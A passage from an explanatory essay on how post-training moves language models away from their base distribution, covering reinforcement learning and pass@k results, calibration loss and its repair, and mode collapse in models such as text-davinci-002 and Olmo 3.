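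Someone who consults a reference work wants to read "Probably" when the answer is uncertain, rather than a "Yes" or "No" picked at random. The base distribution is valuable for its own sake only when the question is about the distribution, such as how people would answer a survey or what a hostile reviewer might write.

The decision-maker view is stronger for tasks with many steps, because small faults compound. People's writing includes slips, digressions and abandoned threads, and a model that reproduces them at their natural rate will sometimes abandon a task halfway. An agent that makes an irreversible mistake on 5% of steps will get through fifty steps without one only about 8% of the time. An agent can also resolve uncertainty by acting. A coding assistant that is uncertain which of two fixes works can run the tests, rather than express that uncertainty by proposing each fix half the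 time.

Even if this argument is right, an agent still needs calibration, because it has to know how unsure it is to decide when to run the tests. Some situations also reward unpredictability, even in a pure decision-maker. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always opens with rock loses to anyone who notices. Varied choices can help too when many copies of one model work at once, because if they all choose the same action, they will all make the same mistake.

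The critics' answer, as with the penalty, is to reward variety directly wherever it is valuable. This seems correct in principle, but is difficult with ordinary RLHF. A reward model scores one response to one prompt, so a joke gets the same score whether or not the user has heard it before. Labellers have a similar problem when they must write a good answer to "give me a random number between 1 and 10", because any single number is as good as any other and the quality lies in the spread across many answers. One researcher guessed that a model trained this way would eventually learn to randomise, but might need orders of magnitude more labels.

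Some methods reward rare good answers, but GX-Chen and colleagues' version produced only small gains on creative questions. Until something works better, the KL penalty remains an easy substitute, though it preserves the variety of web text, which may not be the variety a user wants.

A model can also be both a decision-maker and a generative model. Korbak and colleagues point to frameworks, such as active inference, that describe an agent as minimising its divergence from a distribution of desired behaviour. That distribution could spread probability over ten good plans and give none to the plans people usually write about. So someone can accept that a language model should match a distribution without accepting that it should match the base model's.

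### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Arguments for the third premise usually begin with games. Programs that learned Go and Atari games by reinforcement learning discovered their own strategies and surpassed human players, which they might never have done by imitating human games. Many researchers expected reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to do the same for reasoning in language models.

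Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. To estimate it, they drew n responses to a problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

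pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With k = 1, the metric is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it shows whether the model can solve the problem at all. Small and large values of k can rank models differently. Suppose a trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and another never, while its base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model averages 50% and the base model over 99%.

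Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. For programming and visual reasoning, it started from models that already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results strictly concern base models. The base models got no worked examples in their prompts, which if anything disadvantaged them.

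The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

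Lucky guesses could explain such a pattern, since AIME answers are whole numbers. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems in an easier set of school problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME, excluding an ambiguous case. Programming solutions are harder to guess because they have to pass every test, and the pattern there was similar though not perfect. Among about fifty programming problems with listed results, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did and failed on four that the starting model could solve.

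They also ran a controlled comparison, training one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and testing it on 821 others. MATH500 is a separate, easier test. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
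| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 training steps, the base model and the trained one solve almost the same share of problems when each gets 256 attempts. Five other algorithms gave similar results. One of them, Reinforce++, solved 69.7% of the Omni-MATH test problems, slightly more than the base model, and all six algorithms beat the base model on MATH500 by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. These gaps are too small to show that training added anything, but they don't fit the paper's statement that base models consistently do better when k, the number of attempts, is large.

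The decline with longer training is clearer. Between 150 and 450 steps, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 68.3% to 63.9%, a drop of about 36 problems. But at 128 problems per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes over the same 2,000 training problems. Between 150 and 450 steps, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems, so some of the decline may come from overfitting to a small training set.

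Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so this weak penalty did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap between the two models either. Yue and colleagues sampled the base models at a temperature of 0.6 and removed the least likely tokens, so the distribution that solved so many problems was already a sharpened version of the base distribution. The base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1.0.

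Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in the trained models was already in the base models, partly because the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, comparable to that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. But this test covered two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution contains 20 tokens that the base model finds ten times less likely than the trained model does, the solution's perplexity is only about 5% higher under the base model than under the trained model, while its probability is lower by a factor of 10²⁰. The Qwen team's token-swapping experiment suggests that a few such tokens can account for most of the improvement.

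Interpretability research also suggests that post-training mostly draws on what the base model already contains. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model typically still work on the post-trained version. They add that some features are new, and that the reused ones may be easier to interpret, in which case less carries over than this evidence suggests.

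Reinforcement learning might stay within the base model's range because GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of eight-response groups will contain no correct solution. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining lets a model find correct solutions it would otherwise almost never stumble on, but also makes it rarely try anything that people wouldn't have written.

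A curriculum is one way around this. Training on easier problems first may strengthen skills that raise the success rate on harder ones, until those start producing rewards too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues by claiming that such training can take a model beyond its base. That claim holds only if a curriculum-trained model solves problems that the base model misses even after many attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would do the same. When they widened exploration by sampling 32 responses per problem instead of eight, pass@128 improved slightly, but resource limits kept that run to 220 steps.

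Their experiments did extend the range through distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. This result is a problem for the third premise, because distillation is imitation. It is also a problem for defenders of closeness to the base distribution, because the distilled model gained its new abilities by moving towards a different one. Whether training goes beyond imitation matters less here than whether it supplies solutions the model would not have found for itself.

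Greater reliability, though, is no less valuable than a new ability. A correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if the user can find it, and most requests don't come with a way to check the answers. For someone who reads one answer, the rise in accuracy from 10% to 28% is the entire benefit.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a base model gets each step of a twenty-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The base model would almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts, so the trained model has a new ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, although the base model could already do every step. The example assumes that the steps are independent and that errors are final, but it shows why results on single problems don't settle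 what reinforcement learning does for agents. Yue and colleagues name repeated interaction with an environment as a way past the limit they found.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the third premise. Reinforcement learning made small open models of early 2025 much more likely to solve problems that their base models could already solve occasionally, and sometimes less likely to solve problems that their base models solved only rarely. This evidence doesn't establish a limit on what larger models or longer training could achieve.

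### If all three premises hold

Someone who accepts all three premises has no reason to regret divergence from the base model in itself. On this view, a developer who makes an assistant more accurate or less abusive doesn't have to justify the resulting divergence separately, and anyone who wants to preserve a property of the base distribution has to say who benefits from it.

But a model also departs from the base distribution when it becomes overconfident or tells every user the same joke, and none of the premises supports either change. The argument about best answers even gives a reason to avoid overconfidence, since "Probably" is the best answer only if the model's 80% estimate is accurate.

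The argument also depends on developers being able to train for whatever they need. They can easily train a model to do sums correctly, but the usual reward can't measure variety across thousands of separate conversations, and the base model already had some of that variety without anyone training for it. A developer might accept every premise and still prefer to keep what the base model already has, because rebuilding it later could take more work than leaving it alone.

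## Calibration: what is lost and whether recovering it requires fidelity

An assistant that answers "Probably" helps its user only if the probability behind the word is about right. People on both sides of the argument therefore want a calibrated model, but they disagree about whether a model has to stay close to its base distribution to be calibrated.

### Why predicting text rewards calibration

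Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 80% of the time, and a model gives each of them a probability of p. Its average log loss is:

L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.8. The loss there is about 0.50, compared with about 0.61 for a model that gives 94% and about 0.69 for one that gives 50%. The same calculation works for any true frequency, so pretraining penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence.

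When the answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, this explains most of what happens. Free-form answers are harder to explain because the model never outputs its confidence in a meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to these answers. If a model's samples agree on one answer 70% of the time, on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, then lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They also assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy for the network to learn.

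The adjustment is easy only if the network can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. It can do this for "What is the capital of France?" but usually not for a long calculation. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the module predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. Model size made little difference, and even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly.

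Pretraining makes a model calibrated about facts only where the text is right. For example, the words that follow a quiz question and "Answer:" are usually the correct answer, so predicting them amounts to estimating which answer is true.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

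ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 60% confidence, and six in each group are correct, its confidence is 0.3 too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

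A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has an ECE of zero but is only guessing, because it assigns 25% to each of four options on every question.

A second measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example of twenty answers it is 0.5, no better than chance, because the answers at 60% were right just as often as those at 90%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, reflects both miscalibration and poor separation.

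### Sharpening and the temperature repair

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the logarithm of the odds squares the odds, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If the 80% was accurate, the model is now overconfident by 14 percentage points, though its preferred answer hasn't changed.

The penalised objective for RLHF can produce this effect. If the reward gap between two answers equals β times their starting log-odds, the odds at the optimum are the square of the starting odds. A reward model that gives higher scores to answers the language model already makes more likely will therefore sharpen the language model's distribution.

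Dividing the log-odds by a temperature T reverses uniform sharpening. For example, a temperature of 2 takes odds of 16 to 1 back to 4 to 1. Developers can choose T using a small set of questions with known answers, without changing the network.

A single temperature cannot restore calibration if post-training sharpened some subjects more than others. If post-training doubled the log-odds on medical questions but did not change them on history questions, a temperature of 2 would correct the medical probabilities but turn an accurate 80% on a history question into 67%. Temperature also cannot recover a distinction that training erased. If the base model assigned 80% to its answer on one yes-or-no question and 60% on another, and the post-trained model assigns 99% to both, the two answers will have equal probabilities at every temperature. Temperature also never changes which answer is most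 probable.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) address the first of these problems in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*. Because RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, their method predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report that it improves calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, without losing the performance gains from RLHF.

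### The early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported a quick early experiment on a model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model appeared very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 for every evaluation largely fixed the problem on several tasks. The paper also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

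The best-known comparison came a year later in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but poorly calibrated after post-training, even though post-training improved its results on measures of factuality.

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks in multiple-choice form, including MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. On MMLU, the 33-billion-parameter Llama-1 base model was well calibrated, while Vicuna, an assistant built on it, was overconfident. Every assistant had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the seven tasks, than its base model. Among the larger models, the difference in accuracy between assistant and base model shrank or reversed, but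 the difference in calibration remained.

They also found that base models were underconfident on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained no examples, because the models gave much of their probability to replies that didn't begin with an answer letter. Adding five worked examples fixed this but did little to reduce the assistants' overconfidence.

He and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty about the format of a reply from uncertainty about the answer. Ideally, post-training would settle the format without changing the relative probabilities of the answers, as worked examples do. In their tests of successive training stages, both SFT and preference training also raised confidence in the answer, whether or not accuracy improved. Their ideal requires fidelity only to the base model's relative answer probabilities, which makes sense as long as post-training teaches the model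 nothing new about the answers.

### Whether newer models show the same pattern

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six pairs of models released in 2024 and 2025. They tested each assistant with the plain prompt they gave the base model and again with the chat template, the markup that separates a user's turns from the assistant's. The last three columns give ECE on MMLU.

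| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, assistant with template (%) | Base | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
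| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

In all six pairs, the assistant was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Its Brier score was also worse, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the overconfidence. Most of the calibration loss was present even without the chat template, so it comes from the training itself.

The loss of calibration varied widely. In each family the larger model lost less, and the Llama 3.1 70B assistant ended up about as well calibrated as the Gemma 3 27B base model. The comparison requires both the base and assistant versions of a model, so it covers only open releases. Given the trend with size, the largest commercial systems may be less affected than the small models tested here.

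There are exceptions. Xiao and colleagues left Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B out of their experiments because it was already decently calibrated in their tests. This seems inconsistent with the ECE of 0.167 in the table, but the two groups used different prompts and calculated ECE differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the probability of all four options, while Xiao and colleagues counted only the top one. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 for GLM-4 9B, a post-trained model, on four classification tasks. On three tasks where the model judged its own answers, its ECE was between 0.137 and 0.315.

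Overconfidence is still the usual result of post-training, but it isn't inevitable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes its persistence largely to what developers measure. Most benchmarks give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points per question by guessing and none by abstaining, so training it to score well on the benchmark teaches it to guess.

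### Probabilities, samples and statements

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives an answer, how often the answer recurs across samples, or what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. These can differ, and a good base model is well calibrated on only some of them.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models how likely each of the four options was to be correct, one option at a time. The table shows their results averaged over the six pairs, with the assistants using the chat template. The first row is the ordinary test from the previous table.

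| How confidence is read | ECE, base models | ECE, assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an option is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage the model writes | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase the model chooses, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that wrote "90%" every time would have an ECE of 0.65. The assistants came close to that. The base models were also poor at stating percentages, although their token probabilities were good. Staying faithful to the base model would preserve the estimates inside the network without teaching the model to report them, and most users see only what the model writes.

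Some of the assistants' overconfidence depends on whether the answer appears to be their own. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the method, when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. This is surprising because RLHF can also make models defer to their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it. This reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, without training or reference to the base model.

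Sampling gives different results when a model reasons before it answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models reasoning step by step were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If 60% of a model's attempts reach the right answer and the wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer is almost always right, but its share of the samples, which serves as the measure of confidence, is only 60%. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder mathematics, so the same model can need correction in opposite directions on two sets of problems.

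Changing the temperature affects a model's probabilities and samples, but has much less effect on how confident its wording sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an experiment in which models expressed certainty more often than doubt even at the maximum temperature.

### Why reward models favour confidence

The same paper scored different phrasings with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic statements (those with a marker of certainty) 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. If β is 1, the gap between plain and hedged wording multiplies the odds of the plain version by about 360 at the optimum. The reward model scored plain statements above even emphatic ones, so its main fault was that it penalized hedging. The effect on readers may be much the same as if it had favored emphatic statements, because people relied on plain statements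 86% of the time, on emphatic ones 89% and on hedged ones less than 10%.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this bias more directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of responses from a standard benchmark for reward models, in which one response is known to be better, and appended a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then compared responses that were identical except for that score.

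For the better response in each pair, ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, preferred a high confidence score in 2,884 cases and a low one in 89. That could be reasonable for good answers, but it also preferred the high score for the worse responses, by 2,598 to 374. Without any scores, it picked the worse response in about 8% of pairs. When the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score, it picked the worse one in 59%.

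A second model, trained with DPO, showed the same bias more weakly. It preferred high scores on the worse responses by 1,755 to 1,222.

This bias matters most for stated confidence, because few ordinary responses end with a number. Still, it is a specific cause of part of the overconfidence, and developers can change it. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model to give higher rewards for high confidence scores on good responses and for low confidence scores on bad ones. On GSM8K, training a Llama 3 8B model with this reward model lowered its ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with standard RLHF and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

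Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward r, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards, m. With s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the model then receives:

r + 2 (r − m)(s − 0.5)

If a response scores 1 above the average, stating full confidence earns an extra point and stating none loses a point. If it scores 1 below, full confidence loses a point and none earns one. This discourages confidence in bad answers but doesn't reward accurate percentages. The formula is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model that expects to do slightly better than average does best by stating full confidence.

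A squared penalty avoids this. If an answer is right with probability p, and the reward subtracts the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, the average penalty is:

p (1 − s)² + (1 − p) s²

The expected penalty is lowest when s equals p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inherently conflict with calibration, but its usual rewards don't encourage it. A reward that does requires someone to know which answers are right.

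### Restoring calibration after post-training

If log loss produces calibration in pretraining, a little more training on it after post-training might restore calibration. Xiao and colleagues tried this on four assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all badly overconfident after RLHF or DPO. They fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three collections, then tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same collections and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. The table gives ECE for the top answer.

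| Model | Before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC, before | ARC, temperature | ARC, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning calibrated all four models better than temperature scaling did on familiar questions. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning was clearly better for two models, and temperature scaling was as good or slightly better for the other two. Accuracy rose slightly in every case. A GPT-4 judge preferred the fine-tuned models' responses to the originals in 46% to 62% of comparisons, so the models kept roughly the conversational quality they had gained from preference training.

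This procedure does not use the base model. Xiao and colleagues designed it for cases where only the final assistant is available. The training moves the assistant's probabilities towards how often each answer is correct, which the base model's probabilities had approximated.

A more aggressive version also trained the models on the text of the questions. Accuracy on familiar questions rose to around 83–85% for three of the models, and ECE settled between 0.09 and 0.10. Xiao and colleagues explain this with an accuracy threshold above which a model can no longer become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. But ECE alone doesn't impose such a limit, since a model that is right 83% of the time could give every top answer a probability of 83% and have an ECE of zero. The threshold is better read as describing what training achieves in practice, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how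 to find it for a given network.

Xie, Liu and Yao of Amazon compared SFT, GRPO and DPO by using each to further train the assistant version of Qwen3-4B on the same data. That model had already gone through reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over seven tasks.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
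| After GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT gave the best result by a wide margin. The paper's abstract also claims that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the figures only partly support this. ECE fell under both methods, and AUROC fell only under DPO. Xie and colleagues argue that ECE fell because the models became more accurate while remaining just as confident. That fits GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, better than it fits DPO, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6. The experiment does show that neither method repaired the miscalibration the model started with.

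SFT on the original GSM8K solutions lowered accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas SFT on the model's own correct solutions instead raised it to 94.6%. The successful version was therefore faithful, in a sense, to the post-trained model's way of writing rather than the base model's.

Better calibration also had a practical use. Xie and colleagues built a system that answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. With the original assistant, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to zero or one. With the SFT version, the share ranged from 2% to 84%. At one setting, it looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the improvement of looking up every question.

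However, the training data covered all seven test tasks, so these results don't establish that the model would be calibrated on a subject for which nobody had prepared answers. The ARC-Challenge results are better evidence of transfer, but those questions still had the multiple-choice format the models had trained on.

### Where base models are themselves miscalibrated

Base models are best calibrated on short answers. Over long passages, their uncertainty gradually rises above their log loss on human writing. Cao and colleagues call this a failure of entropy calibration.

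Their explanation starts with rare words and ideas. A model has to give some probability to items that it saw only once in training, and it has little idea of how to continue after writing one. In their simplified account, a single such item derails the rest of the text. Let the frequency of the item at rank r be proportional to 1/r^α, so that a larger α means fewer rare items. After m training examples, the chance of producing an item seen only once is proportional to:

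m^(1/α − 1)

The measured α for computer code is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3, so a thousand times as much data makes derailment ten times rarer. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero. New rare items keep turning up, so more data barely helps. Drift measured in real models roughly fits this pattern, shrinking moderately with scale on code and hardly at all on prose.

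This is consistent with the log-loss argument, because pretraining never trains a model to continue its own text. But a perfectly faithful assistant would inherit the drift. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction is possible. It would adjust each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the text would become afterwards, which would steer the model away from tokens that lead to drift. The correction is impractical because it would require a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

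### Calibration as a goal of its own

The base model is a poor standard for calibration. The confidence percentages it states are unreliable, it is underconfident when it reasons, and its long passages drift. Its confidence also becomes out of date whenever post-training improves the answers. The Llama 3.1 8B assistant is right about 6 percentage points more often than its base model on MMLU, so an assistant that kept its base model's average confidence would be underconfident there. The fine-tuning experiments also show that calibration can be restored without using the base model.

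Fidelity keeps one practical advantage, which is that pretraining calibrates a model on any subject people write about, without labeled answers. The training methods described above all needed questions with known answers, or at least a signal of which responses were good, and researchers tested them mostly on multiple-choice questions or short problems. Presenting the model's answer as if it came from the user needs no labels, but it only narrows the calibration gap between assistants and base models. For a question about an obscure contract or an unusual illness, the base model's probabilities may be the only ones that training has checked against a wide range of text.

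A developer can use the base model's probabilities without keeping the assistant close to them. He et al. calibrate an assistant with its base model's distribution, using a few examples from each task. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the pretrained model to correct the assistant's confidence, without changing the assistant's parameters. The approach should work best where the two models agree on the answer. If the assistant has learned the right answer to a question that its base model gets wrong, the base model's low confidence in that answer is misleading.

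Calibration is therefore better treated as a separate goal, for which the base distribution is useful evidence. It is still a reason to avoid sharpening the model where the reward is unrelated to correctness, because doing so worsens calibration without improving accuracy. Developers who move further from the base distribution have to check the model's confidence in each area where people will rely on it, and benchmarks that score only accuracy don't measure this.

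## Mode collapse and whether the lost variety was worth keeping

Sharpening a model's probabilities makes its answers more confident and more alike. Developers can check confidence against the facts, but they have no similar test for how varied the answers should be. Some of what a base model writes is wrong or useless, so narrowing its range of answers may help, hurt, or do some of both.

### A strong preference for 97

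Much of the discussion of mode collapse in language models goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), which compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the older base model davinci. Davinci's replies to the prompt "Are bugs real?" varied widely. Nearly all of text-davinci-002's replies began with a statement that there was no one answer to the question, and the model often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. It gave almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?"

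The two models also differed when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. People are bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates a person should be somewhat biased too. To rule out that explanation, janus tried prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. It came close to an even spread only when the prompt looked like a Python interpreter session, where its spread was more even than davinci's. Evidently it could still produce an even spread but didn't do so in a conversation.

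Raising the temperature did not bring the variety back. At 1.4 the replies to "Are bugs real?" hardly changed, and at 1.9 they followed the usual template at first but soon turned into nonsense. To see why, suppose the template's next word has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.9%, and 50,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.9, the template's word falls to about 17% and the sensible alternatives rise to only 4%. The senseless tokens get 78%, because there are so many of them.

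The sameness also went beyond single words. janus rewrote part of a reply, for example by adding that some people naively mistake shadows for real things. The model continued sensibly from the new sentence but then ended exactly as before, saying that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real.

The original post wrongly blamed RLHF. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, describes the actual method as fine-tuning on highly rated samples. It also reports tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF and which did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not choose numbers consistently more randomly than either post-trained model. The follow-up suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF may have kept text-davinci-003 closer to its starting point.

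Two problems weaken some of the original evidence for mode collapse. In one of the earlier examples, text-davinci-002 kept ending a story with the narrator walking out, but someone also left in six of ten continuations from davinci. Commenters also pointed out that text-davinci-002's actual base model was code-davinci-002, so comparing it with davinci doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

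The follow-up is also limited because it measured only how random a single number was. One commenter objected that a model can vary its words while always reaching the same outcome, and mentioned a model whose stories all ended in wedding parties. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems more alike than those of text-davinci-002. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) supports the distinction, reporting that supervised and reward-based training affect the diversity of next-token predictions differently from the diversity of whole outputs.

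### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Finding which stage of training causes the loss requires whole responses from a model at every stage. The Olmo 3 release made this possible, and Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions: the base model, three successive stages of Think, three of Instruct, and six versions of RL-Zero. They used 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They removed any reasoning from the 16 responses to each prompt and represented the meaning of each answer as a vector. Their main measure is the average distance between pairs of vectors, which is zero when all the answers mean the same.

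The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of distinct answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The next table shows the loss at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
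| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row needs care because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Instruct's own SFT stage restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, and DPO then removed most of that gain.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to training data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million responses written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the two lines also differ in their starting points and in whether the training responses include reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

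A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training on narrow data narrows what a model writes about. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The fewer topics the stories covered, the fewer the model wrote about. The sets were the same size, so the difference came from the range of topics.

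But broader data may not be enough. Think and Instruct ended with about the same diversity even though they lost it at different stages. In Instruct, the wider range of examples seems to have only delayed the loss until DPO.

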